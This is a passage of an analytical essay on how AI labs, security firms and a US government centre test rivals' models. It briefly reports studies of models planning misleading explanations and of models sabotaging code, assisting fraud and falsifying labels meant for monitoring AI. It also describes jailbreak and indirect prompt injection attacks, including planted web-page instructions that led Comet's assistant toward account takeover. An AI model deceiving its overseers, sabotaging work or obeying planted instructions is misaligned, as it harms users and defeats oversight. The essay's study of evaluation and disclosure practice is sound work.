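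The reports are more useful where they overlap. Both companies found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to lead into harmful answers than o3, and this finding is fairly secure because OpenAI had already reported both models' weakness to jailbreaks. The results differ more for o4-mini, which did well on OpenAI's jailbreak tests but cooperated readily with misuse on Anthropic's. This may be because the model is good at resisting disguised requests but bad at refusing plain ones.

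The disagreement also led to conflicting press reports about o4-mini. VentureBeat grouped it with o3 among the models that resist jailbreaks, and Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that o3 and o4-mini were both in line with Anthropic's own models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) grouped o4-mini with the models more willing to cooperate with abuse, as Anthropic had.

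Companies that test each other may also tacitly agree to go easy on each other. If OpenAI expects Anthropic to publish something embarrassing, it can threaten to do the same, and both reports may end up milder. The published results suggest that neither company could suppress every embarrassing finding, since Anthropic reported that OpenAI's models helped with bioweapons and OpenAI reported examples of Opus 4 planning misleading explanations. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company dropped a test or softened a passage. If the companies had published their lists of tests before starting, readers could at least have checked that the reports accounted for every test.

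OpenAI seems to have described Anthropic's findings gently. It wrote that "our reasoning models like OpenAI o3 showed robustness" but did not mention o4-mini. It compared the misuse findings to its own work on hate speech and illicit advice, which is a mild way to refer to bioweapons and terrorism. It also repeatedly noted that its newly launched GPT-5 had improved. However, OpenAI linked to Anthropic's full report and recommended reading both, so readers could see what it had played down.

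The arrangement still had benefits that a one-sided test might not have had. Each company relaxed safeguards for the other, and each had its models tested by people with different concerns. OpenAI said that Anthropic's scenarios on topics such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour went beyond its own internal priorities. Anthropic also released evaluation materials, which outsiders can use to check its work without relying on either company's goodwill.

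A larger group of companies could reduce the risk of mutual leniency. If company A tested B, B tested C and C tested A, no company could retaliate directly against its own tester. The companies could still agree to go easy on one another, but that would take more coordination.

### Withdrawn access and an abandoned second agreement

The company under test also has a more direct veto, because it controls access to its models. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access on 29 July 2025, according to a Wired report of 1 August quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. The two companies had run their joint tests in June and July, and they published the reports four weeks after the cut-off.

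Anthropic said that OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, breaching terms that bar customers from building competing products. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called this "industry standard". Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI defended the access as a way of benchmarking and improving safety.

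According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the joint exercise. There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing OpenAI for its findings. But a safety comparison is hard to separate from competitive research when the same company does both, and under this arrangement Anthropic decides how to classify the work.

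On the day the reports appeared, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argued for more tests of this kind in an interview with Zeff (2025), *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. The companies don't appear to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the 2025 exercise but no second one up to July 2026.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close to a new agreement. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* relays the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data. Warnings about a model are most useful before its release, so leaving out unreleased models would have repeated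 a limitation of the first exercise, in which OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results on its older models came out.

Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, and suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where a competitor's model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. The promise not to keep data would have addressed the second risk if each company trusted the other to honour it. A documented warning from a rival could also be costly in court. Elon Musk, who has also proposed cross-testing, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a company released a model despite such a warning.

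Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't stay voluntary, because the first company to accept it takes on a legal risk that the others avoid. Requiring every company to take part would remove that disadvantage, but it wouldn't make rivals test each other harshly. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies could certify each other and keep smaller competitors out. Some of the idea's supporters have a stake in it. Musk's xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman, who called it "the smartest safety idea in months", runs AI at Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic.

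In 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on steps to address safety problems (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also expanding their use of outside evaluators, whose own independence is in question.

Anthropic's researchers still test rivals' models without a reciprocal arrangement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. The team included a researcher from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which gives the work some outside involvement. When testing is one-way, the tester doesn't have to fear retaliation, but the tested company has no matching report of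 its own to set beside the result.

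## Security companies that attack rivals' AI products

Security companies also test other firms' products without a reciprocal arrangement, and many sell protection against the failures they find. A successful attack is good advertising, so they have a reason to make it look easy. But they are skilled enough to find real flaws the maker has missed.

### Cisco's 50 requests to DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. Within days Cisco published a security test of it, run by researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence. They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each. The program succeeded against R1 on all 50. It succeeded against OpenAI's o1-preview on 26% and against the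 other models on between 36% and 96%, according to SecurityWeek. ITPro lists the other models as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

Fifty random requests are enough to establish a gap as large as the one between R1 and o1-preview. The usual 95% intervals put R1's attack success rate above 93% and o1-preview's between 16% and 40%. But a sample of 50 can't show that R1 was the weakest model. A model with a 96% rate resisted two of the 50 requests, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. One reader commented under Cisco's post that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better" on its chart. HarmBench is also public, so a developer could have trained its model to refuse those specific requests.

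Cisco's requests were fixed, but a program searched for a way to get each one answered, and Cisco counted a request as a failure if the program found any. Fortune (2025) wrote that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts, which wrongly suggests a set of ready-made tricks. Cisco didn't publish the number of tries. If it was 30, and each try was independent, a model that fails on 20% of tries would fail on 99.9% of requests, and one that fails on 1% of tries would fail on 26%. Cisco's fourfold gap could therefore reflect a twentyfold difference per try. R1 still comes out weaker than o1-preview, as long as both faced the same limit on tries.

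Cisco may also have compared a model running without filters to one running with them. Customers could use o1-preview only through a hosted service, whose operator can run filters around the model, and Cisco credited o1's resistance to "model guardrails". R1 can run without filters, and Cisco doesn't specify who hosted the copy it tested or what filters were on. If filters stopped half of the attacks that got past o1-preview itself, the model's attack success rate without them would be 52%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 74 percentage points to 48.

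Cisco's figures are useful to a business choosing between a hosted o1-preview and its own unfiltered copy of R1. They are less useful for judging how carefully DeepSeek trained its model, because that requires comparing models without added filters. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the two models the reader had picked out, is a closer match for R1 because it is also free to download.

Cisco went beyond its data when it suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". As another reader objected, DeepSeek may have put little work into safety, and a test of finished models can't show which explanation is right. Later in the post, Cisco recommended third-party guardrails and noted that its test, which cost less than $50, used a method similar to the one in its AI Defense product.

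The main finding has held up better than the explanation. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research group FAR.AI in 2026, reported attack success rates of 98% to 100% against a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in every area it tested. FAR.AI doesn't share Cisco's interest in selling guardrails. The US government, which has a different stake, also tested DeepSeek's models later.

### Brave's report on Perplexity's Comet

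Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can read pages and act on the user's behalf. Brave makes a competing browser and was building a similar assistant when it examined Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Brave's Chaikin and Sahib, reports that Comet gave its language model the text of a web page without separating it from the user's own instructions. An attacker could plant instructions in a page and have the assistant follow them, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In the demonstration, the user only had to ask for a summary of a page while logged in to an email account. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

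Brave used coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to the maker, allowing time for a fix and then publishing.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave finds the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives one week's notice of publication |
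| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the flaw is gone |
| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| Later | Brave finds that the fix is still incomplete and reports the problem again |

Perplexity didn't dispute the flaw. According to PPC Land, its head of communications said that the flaw was fixed and that the company had worked directly with Brave. This and Brave's last update may both be true if Perplexity had blocked the demonstrated attack but not all similar ones.

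The best support for Brave comes from Trail of Bits, a firm that Perplexity paid to audit Comet and that had no rival browser to promote. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the audit, carried out in April 2025 before Comet's launch, in which planted instructions got the assistant to leak a user's Gmail messages. Perplexity's security lead said the audit had helped to close these gaps before launch, but Brave found the same kind of weakness three months after the audit.

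Trail of Bits published its findings in February 2026, ten months after the audit. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists no third-party testing of Comet. So for the six months after Brave published its report, the public could learn more about this weakness from a competitor than from the independent audit.

Brave's report shows that Comet could be attacked, but not that it was less safe than other AI browsers. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, calls prompt injection "a fundamental property of current LLM technology", and Trail of Bits says the weaknesses aren't unique to Comet. Brave had also looked at another product, Nanobrowser, but published no result for it, and Brave's own assistant couldn't yet browse on a user's behalf. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that measures how often attacks work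 from red-teaming that provides an "existence proof". Brave's test was the second kind, which requires only one successful attack.

Brave's later disclosures were less complete. When it published more browser flaws in October 2025, Willison noted that the post did not make clear whether the browsers' makers had fixed them.

### SquareX and the hidden Comet feature

SquareX sells a browser extension that protects companies against attacks. On 19 November 2025 it announced that Comet contained a hidden feature that let the browser's built-in extensions run commands on the user's computer, which ordinary browsers block. The headline of its press release, *Obscure MCP API in Comet Browser Breaches User Trust* (2025), included the phrase "full device control". *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, also by SquareX, presents a demonstration that ends with ransomware running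 on the machine, and advertises the company's product on the same page.

The feature accepted commands only through Perplexity's own website and the browser's built-in extensions, so an attacker first had to take over one of those. In the demonstration, SquareX's researchers switched on the browser's developer mode and installed a malicious copy of a built-in extension by hand.

Perplexity called this "fake security research" and the scenario "contrived", as SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reports. It objected mainly that a person, not the assistant, had loaded the malware. It also said that users must consent when they set up the feature and again for later commands. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another security company, partly agreed, saying in Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* that the attack "requires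 clearing a significant bar".

SquareX replied that it had never claimed Comet installed the malicious extension. It said it used an extension because this let it demonstrate the feature's power without breaking into Perplexity, and that a real attacker would more likely compromise the website or the network connection, which requires less from the user. It also said that no permission request had ever appeared. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* reports SquareX's statement that three outside researchers had replicated the attack.

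After the report came out, Perplexity disabled the feature in an unannounced update. It confirmed the change to Help Net Security (*Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*), attributing it to an "abundance of caution". A company may switch off a harmless feature to end a bad news story, so the change isn't an admission that the feature was dangerous. But Perplexity never denied that the feature existed or that it ran commands on the user's computer. The two companies disagreed about consent and how likely an attack was.

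The chance of harm is the probability that an attacker meets the preconditions, multiplied by the probability that the attack then works. SquareX showed that the second probability was high but didn't measure the first. If one user in 10,000 could be persuaded to install the malicious extension, the risk to each user would be small and only those few would be affected. A one in 10,000 chance that someone takes over Perplexity's website would give each user the same odds, but an attack could then reach every Comet user at once. SquareX's demonstration illustrated the extension risk, but its stronger argument was about a website takeover. Perplexity replied to that argument that SquareX knew nothing about its internal safeguards, which is true of any outsider.

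SquareX and Perplexity also disagreed about the private report. SquareX said it notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. Perplexity said it received a link to a document it couldn't open, asked for access and got no reply. Publishing the correspondence would settle this. To settle the question of consent, a neutral person would need to run a copy of Comet from before the update and see whether it asks for permission.

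### AISLE, small models and Claude Mythos

In the next dispute, a security company challenged a claim about capability by trying to show that a rival's achievement was less special than it looked. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old flaw in another, OpenBSD.

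AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs such flaws using models from several developers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small or cheap models the short, self-contained function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and asked them to check it for weaknesses. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort, whose company sells such a system, concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model".

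The Mythos runs had started from a whole program. Anthropic's scaffold had the model rank the program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then assigned one agent to each file to read the code and run the software. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed.

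A search is harder mainly because of false alarms. Suppose one file among $N$ contains a flaw, and a model reports it with probability $s$ but also reports a flaw in each clean file with probability $f$. The share of its reports that are correct is then roughly

$$\frac{s}{s+f(N-1)}.$$

When the tester hands over the faulty code, $N$ is 1 and false alarms don't matter. But FreeBSD's core has about 35,000 files, so even with $s=1$ and a false alarm rate of 1%, a search would return about 350 false flaws along with the single real one. A model that calls everything dangerous would pass Fort's test but be useless in a search. Cloudflare reports from experience that models asked to find bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not".

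Fort's first post didn't measure false alarms on the FreeBSD code. A reader, Chase Brower, then tried one of the models on the repaired function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort responded by running six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* called this "terrible specificity". The false alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, which looks less like a known flaw, but Fort's experiment didn't measure the difference.

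Another vendor, Semgrep, measured the effect of narrowing the task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models either the whole file or just the faulty function, eight times each. The three leading commercial models identified how the FreeBSD flaw worked in 2 of 24 runs with the whole file and 16 of 24 with only the function. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, concluded that such software should first pick out suspicious code for the models to examine. The models in its whole-file test also had less help than Mythos, which could run the program.

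Fort had stated most of these limits in the original post. The models received the function directly, often with hints, so their results were an "upper bound" on what they would achieve in an autonomous search. They had no tools and didn't have to build working attacks. Fort wrote that Mythos was almost certainly very capable and that only the claim of exclusivity was overstated. The full transcripts were public, so critics could examine the hints. Headline writers were less careful. The Decoder, for example, announced that the "myth" of Claude Mythos was crumbling.

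Fort then removed some of the help. In *System Over Model*, AISLE's simple scanner gave each model the whole 1,653-line file and had an extra stage to filter out false alarms. Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. This is much better, but the count excludes any false alarms about other parts of the file, and Fort built the scanner after the flaw was known. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent blogger clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open models, and at first both appeared to miss the flaw.

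The scan of FreeBSD's entire core is better evidence, because nobody had told the models where to look. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic filter, and Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 top-ranked ones. Fort writes that "a number of these" were real but doesn't say how many. A FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed one, and the project's security team was investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. The computing for all this work cost under $100, not counting the time people spent reviewing the reports.

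So Fort was right that cheap models can find serious, previously unknown flaws when they run inside a good system. That doesn't make them equal to Mythos, and the biggest difference may be in turning flaws into working attacks, which AISLE didn't test. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did this 181 times with known Firefox flaws, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. AISLE has since said it doesn't claim to match Mythos at this.

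The lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, also had doubts about Anthropic's announcement. After seeing what Mythos found in curl, the developer wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that the hype was "primarily marketing", while noting that curl was only one codebase. The developer works for neither firm, though curl uses AISLE's analyser. AISLE later quoted the remark in its advertising. According to a notice on its website, AISLE is joining the model developer Cohere, which competes with Anthropic more directly than AISLE does.

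### What an outsider needs to judge an attack

An attack path is the full chain of steps and preconditions by which an attack succeeds. Much of the argument in these four cases was about a step or precondition that the first announcement had left out or played down.

| Detail | Cisco | Brave | SquareX | AISLE's first post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | R1, host not stated | Comet in July and August 2025 | Comet before the November update | Named models and a known flaw |
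| Settings | Randomness at its lowest; filters not stated | User logged in to email | Developer mode on | One question, no tools |
| Human actions | None by a user | Asking for a summary | Installing an extension by hand | Tester picked out the function |
| Attempts made | Not stated per request | Not stated | Not stated | One per model, later three |
| Failures | A rate for every model | Retests only | None mentioned | Missed flaws; false alarms added later |
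| Notice to the maker | None mentioned | 26 days before publication | 15 days before, in dispute | Not needed, as the flaws were public |

The headline should include what the user has to do for an attack to succeed, because that largely determines who is at risk. Brave's attack needed one click that Comet users make every day, while SquareX's demonstration needed steps that few users would take. A reader who knows only that both attacks succeeded would rate them equally serious.

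Brave needed only one successful attack to prove that a flaw existed, though 99 failures beforehand would have made the flaw less urgent. The number of attempts and failures matters more in a ranking like Cisco's. Chouldechova and colleagues found that outsiders often can't correct an unequal comparison afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed logs, so a tester has to record attempts from the start.

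The exact version and wording matter when replicating an attack. Trail of Bits found that one of its attacks on Comet stopped working after a trivial change to the text. An outsider who fails to reproduce a published attack may have changed a small detail, or the maker may have updated the product since.

### Disclosing an attack without handing it to attackers

Publishing enough detail for outsiders to check an attack also allows criminals to repeat it. Perplexity said that SquareX's report would prompt many people to try attacks, and that if even one succeeded, "we've still failed our users". The company had an interest in discouraging such reports, but the risk is real. FAR.AI found that a publicly available jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A browser's maker can send everyone an update, but nobody can repair the copies of an open model that people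 have already downloaded, so full instructions for attacking one stay useful for longer.

Delaying publication reduces this risk, but when the finder and the maker compete, the finder gains publicity by publishing while the flaw still matters, and the maker gains from waiting. Brave waited 26 days, which turned out to be too short for a complete fix, though Perplexity's first repair took two days and Brave believed the flaw was gone when it published. Trail of Bits waited ten months, which protected users from copycats but also withheld the audit's warning while the weakness persisted. Anthropic commits to a limit of 90 days plus 45 after it reports a flaw. A limit announced in advance is harder to adjust for commercial reasons than one chosen case by case.

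In the meantime, the finder can publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues did this for flaws they couldn't yet describe, which matters because over 99% of those Mythos had found were still unpatched. Fort did the same for the 26-year-old FreeBSD flaw, but said that the write-up might change, and a revised version would no longer match. A hash proves only that a document existed by the date the hash was published, and the claim in it may still be wrong. A company could also publish hashes for ten claims and later reveal only the three that held up, which would mislead readers who didn't keep count of the rest.

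Whoever finds a flaw can also show the full attack to a neutral party, who repeats it and publishes the result and its conditions but not the steps. FreeBSD's maintainers partly filled this role for AISLE, because they had to understand the flaws to fix them and had no stake in whether AISLE or Anthropic looked better. SquareX's three outside researchers could have done the same for Comet if SquareX had named them and they had published what they saw, including whether the browser ever asked for permission.

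## The US government tests Chinese models

A government laboratory sells neither browsers nor language models, so it could be the neutral party that SquareX and Perplexity lacked. But the US government has an interest in the result when the rivals are American and Chinese.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department, runs the tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in June 2025 out of the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2025) described it as the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include evaluating "adversary" systems alongside American ones, guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The center's new name, CAISSI,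 follows an instruction reported in September 2026 in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026). The center published its evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 under the old name.

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI designs, runs and judges these contests and publishes the results, while its parent department promotes American industry. CAISI also has a mandate to collaborate with American developers, and no comparable relationship with Chinese ones.

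### DeepSeek in September 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first evaluation on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the downloadable gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

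The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The security gaps were much larger. CAISI tested agent hijacking, the kind of attack Brave demonstrated on Comet. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as American frontier models. NIST announced only this ratio, which could mean 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8%. Cisco's test of R1 and FAR.AI's later test of V4 Pro agree with the jailbreak result, so it doesn't depend on trusting CAISI.

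NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". Its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. MeriTalk wrongly reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. If GPT-5 mini costs $65 where V3.1 costs $100, V3.1 costs about 54% more.

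Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI was more careful in the report. According to MeriTalk, it wrote that its measurements had known limitations and that including a model did not assert that model's "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general".

Lutnick's statement fits GPT-5 better than it fits American AI as a whole. That December, CAISI published scores for eight capability benchmarks. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all of them, by 33.5 points on the hacking test Cybench but by only 0.8 on a test of general knowledge. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight and Opus 4 on three. All the American models tested came from two companies, and MeriTalk noted the absence of xAI's Grok, which has a record of producing misinformation. Within days of the report, Axios quoted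 Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who hoped it would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices.

### How the method changed

CAISI's next evaluation, in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, "in particular" in hacking and mathematics. This emphasis is odd, because some of the model's largest gains were in those two fields. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on the hacking test CVE-Bench, against 36.7% for V3.1, and 93.1% on one mathematics test, against 91.8% for GPT-5. CAISI printed every score next to this summary, so readers could correct the impression themselves.

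CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions since September and warned against comparing these results with the September ones.

| Evaluation | Capability tests | How CAISI summed them up | Cost comparison | Security and related tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | 13 of the 19 benchmarks | Separate scores | Yes | Hijacking, jailbreaks, party narratives |
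| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 8 benchmarks | Separate scores | No | Censorship only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 9 benchmarks in five domains | One overall score and a lag in months | Yes | None |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 9 benchmarks in four domains | One overall score, plus one for hacking | No | Hijacking, jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with the UK | 1 benchmark and a simulated network | One score for hacking | No | Whether safeguards stopped hacking tasks |

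### Turning nine tests into one score

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j),\qquad\text{where }\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

CAISI chooses the values of each model's ability, $\theta_i$, and each task's difficulty, $\delta_j$, that best fit the recorded results. The odds that a model succeeds at a task, $p/(1-p)$, equal $e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$. The ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI reports ability on a scale like Elo, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

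OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 Pro 800 and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini 749. GPT-5.5's advantage over V4 Pro is therefore

$$10^{(1260-800)/400}=10^{1.15}\approx 14,$$

or odds of about 14 to 1. CAISI gives a margin of 28 points either way on both scores, so if the errors are independent the true ratio probably lies between 11 and 18.

With 14 times the odds of solving each task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance where V4 Pro has 50%, and a 61% chance where V4 Pro has 10%. This doesn't mean that it solves 14 times as many tasks. The gap in a benchmark's overall score is smaller, because most benchmarks contain many tasks that both models solve or both fail. Suppose V4 Pro's chance is 1% on a third of the tasks, 50% on another third and 99% on the rest. It would score 50% overall, and a model with 14 times the odds on every task would score only about 69%.

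CAISI weighted five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. The table gives the resulting weights for a model that took these nine tests.

| Domain | Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
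| Software | PortBench (held out) | 10% | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 20% | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

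Hacking and abstract reasoning had one test each, so each of those tests counted three times as much as a mathematics test. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points in hacking and 33 in abstract reasoning. A weighted average of the percentages, which is simpler than CAISI's calculation, gives an idea of the effect. GPT-5.5 leads by 14 points if every benchmark has equal weight and by 20 if every domain does. Hacking and abstract reasoning account for nearly three-quarters of the 20-point lead.

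I don't think the rule was unreasonable, because the alternative would have given a third of the weight to mathematics tests on which every model scored at least 90%.

CAISI's rule does give a lot of weight to a single test, though, and CAISI ran V4 Pro on only a subset of the tasks in that test, CTF-Archive. It estimated the full score using the same statistical model.

By July, CAISI had changed its list of benchmarks again. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company, dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a second hacking test, ExploitBench. CAISI had put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, and it judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Some of this apparent progress by Chinese developers may come from dropping ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. On the eight benchmarks that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2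 led by seven points on CTF-Archive but scored within about two points of V4 Pro on the rest.

### Public tests against held-out ones

DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement.

V4 Pro averaged slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on the six public tests other than CTF-Archive, but scored 16 and 17 points lower on the two held-out tests. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained its model, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public questions.

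Two other results in the table make that explanation less certain. V4 Pro was also 14 points behind on CTF-Archive, which CAISI built but describes as public in its July assessment. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, has almost the same pattern of scores as V4 Pro, with 73% on the public software test and 41% on the held-out one. Either both developers over-fitted to public tests, or the newer tests are better at separating the strongest models from the rest. Testing the models on new questions written to the same specification as an old public benchmark could show which explanation is right.

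CAISI says that it committed to its test suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. A tester that chose benchmarks afterwards could produce almost any lag it wanted from the table. But CAISI made this statement when it published the results, and a dated public list would have let outsiders confirm it. The commitment also didn't cover the charts. To contrast its findings with DeepSeek's, CAISI plotted the tests on which V4 Pro lagged, although V4 Pro had beaten Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests.

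### The critics' case

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the September 2025 report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford also has a stake, as a builder of open models with few restrictions, such as Dolphin, and discloses this work in the essay.

One of Hartford's objections is that nobody can verify private benchmarks. PortBench is the only one of the nine capability tests in the table that CAISI both built and kept private, since ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. If V4 Pro had matched GPT-5.5 on PortBench, the 20-point gap in the weighted average would have shrunk to roughly 16 or 17 points, so even a thoroughly unfair PortBench couldn't have produced most of the gap. The objection is much stronger for security, because the hijacking test in the GLM-5.2 assessment and both tests of harmful requests are private.

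A tester could also lower a rival model's score by running it badly. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of the developer's scores and used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. These checks make a serious configuration error unlikely. They are weaker evidence about long tasks that require tools, because a fault that affects those tasks might not affect short questions with a single answer.

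Hartford also complained that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI had included gpt-oss, but not Llama or Mistral. Hartford expected a wider comparison to show that open models in general have weaker safety training. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 is some evidence against this, since the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak.

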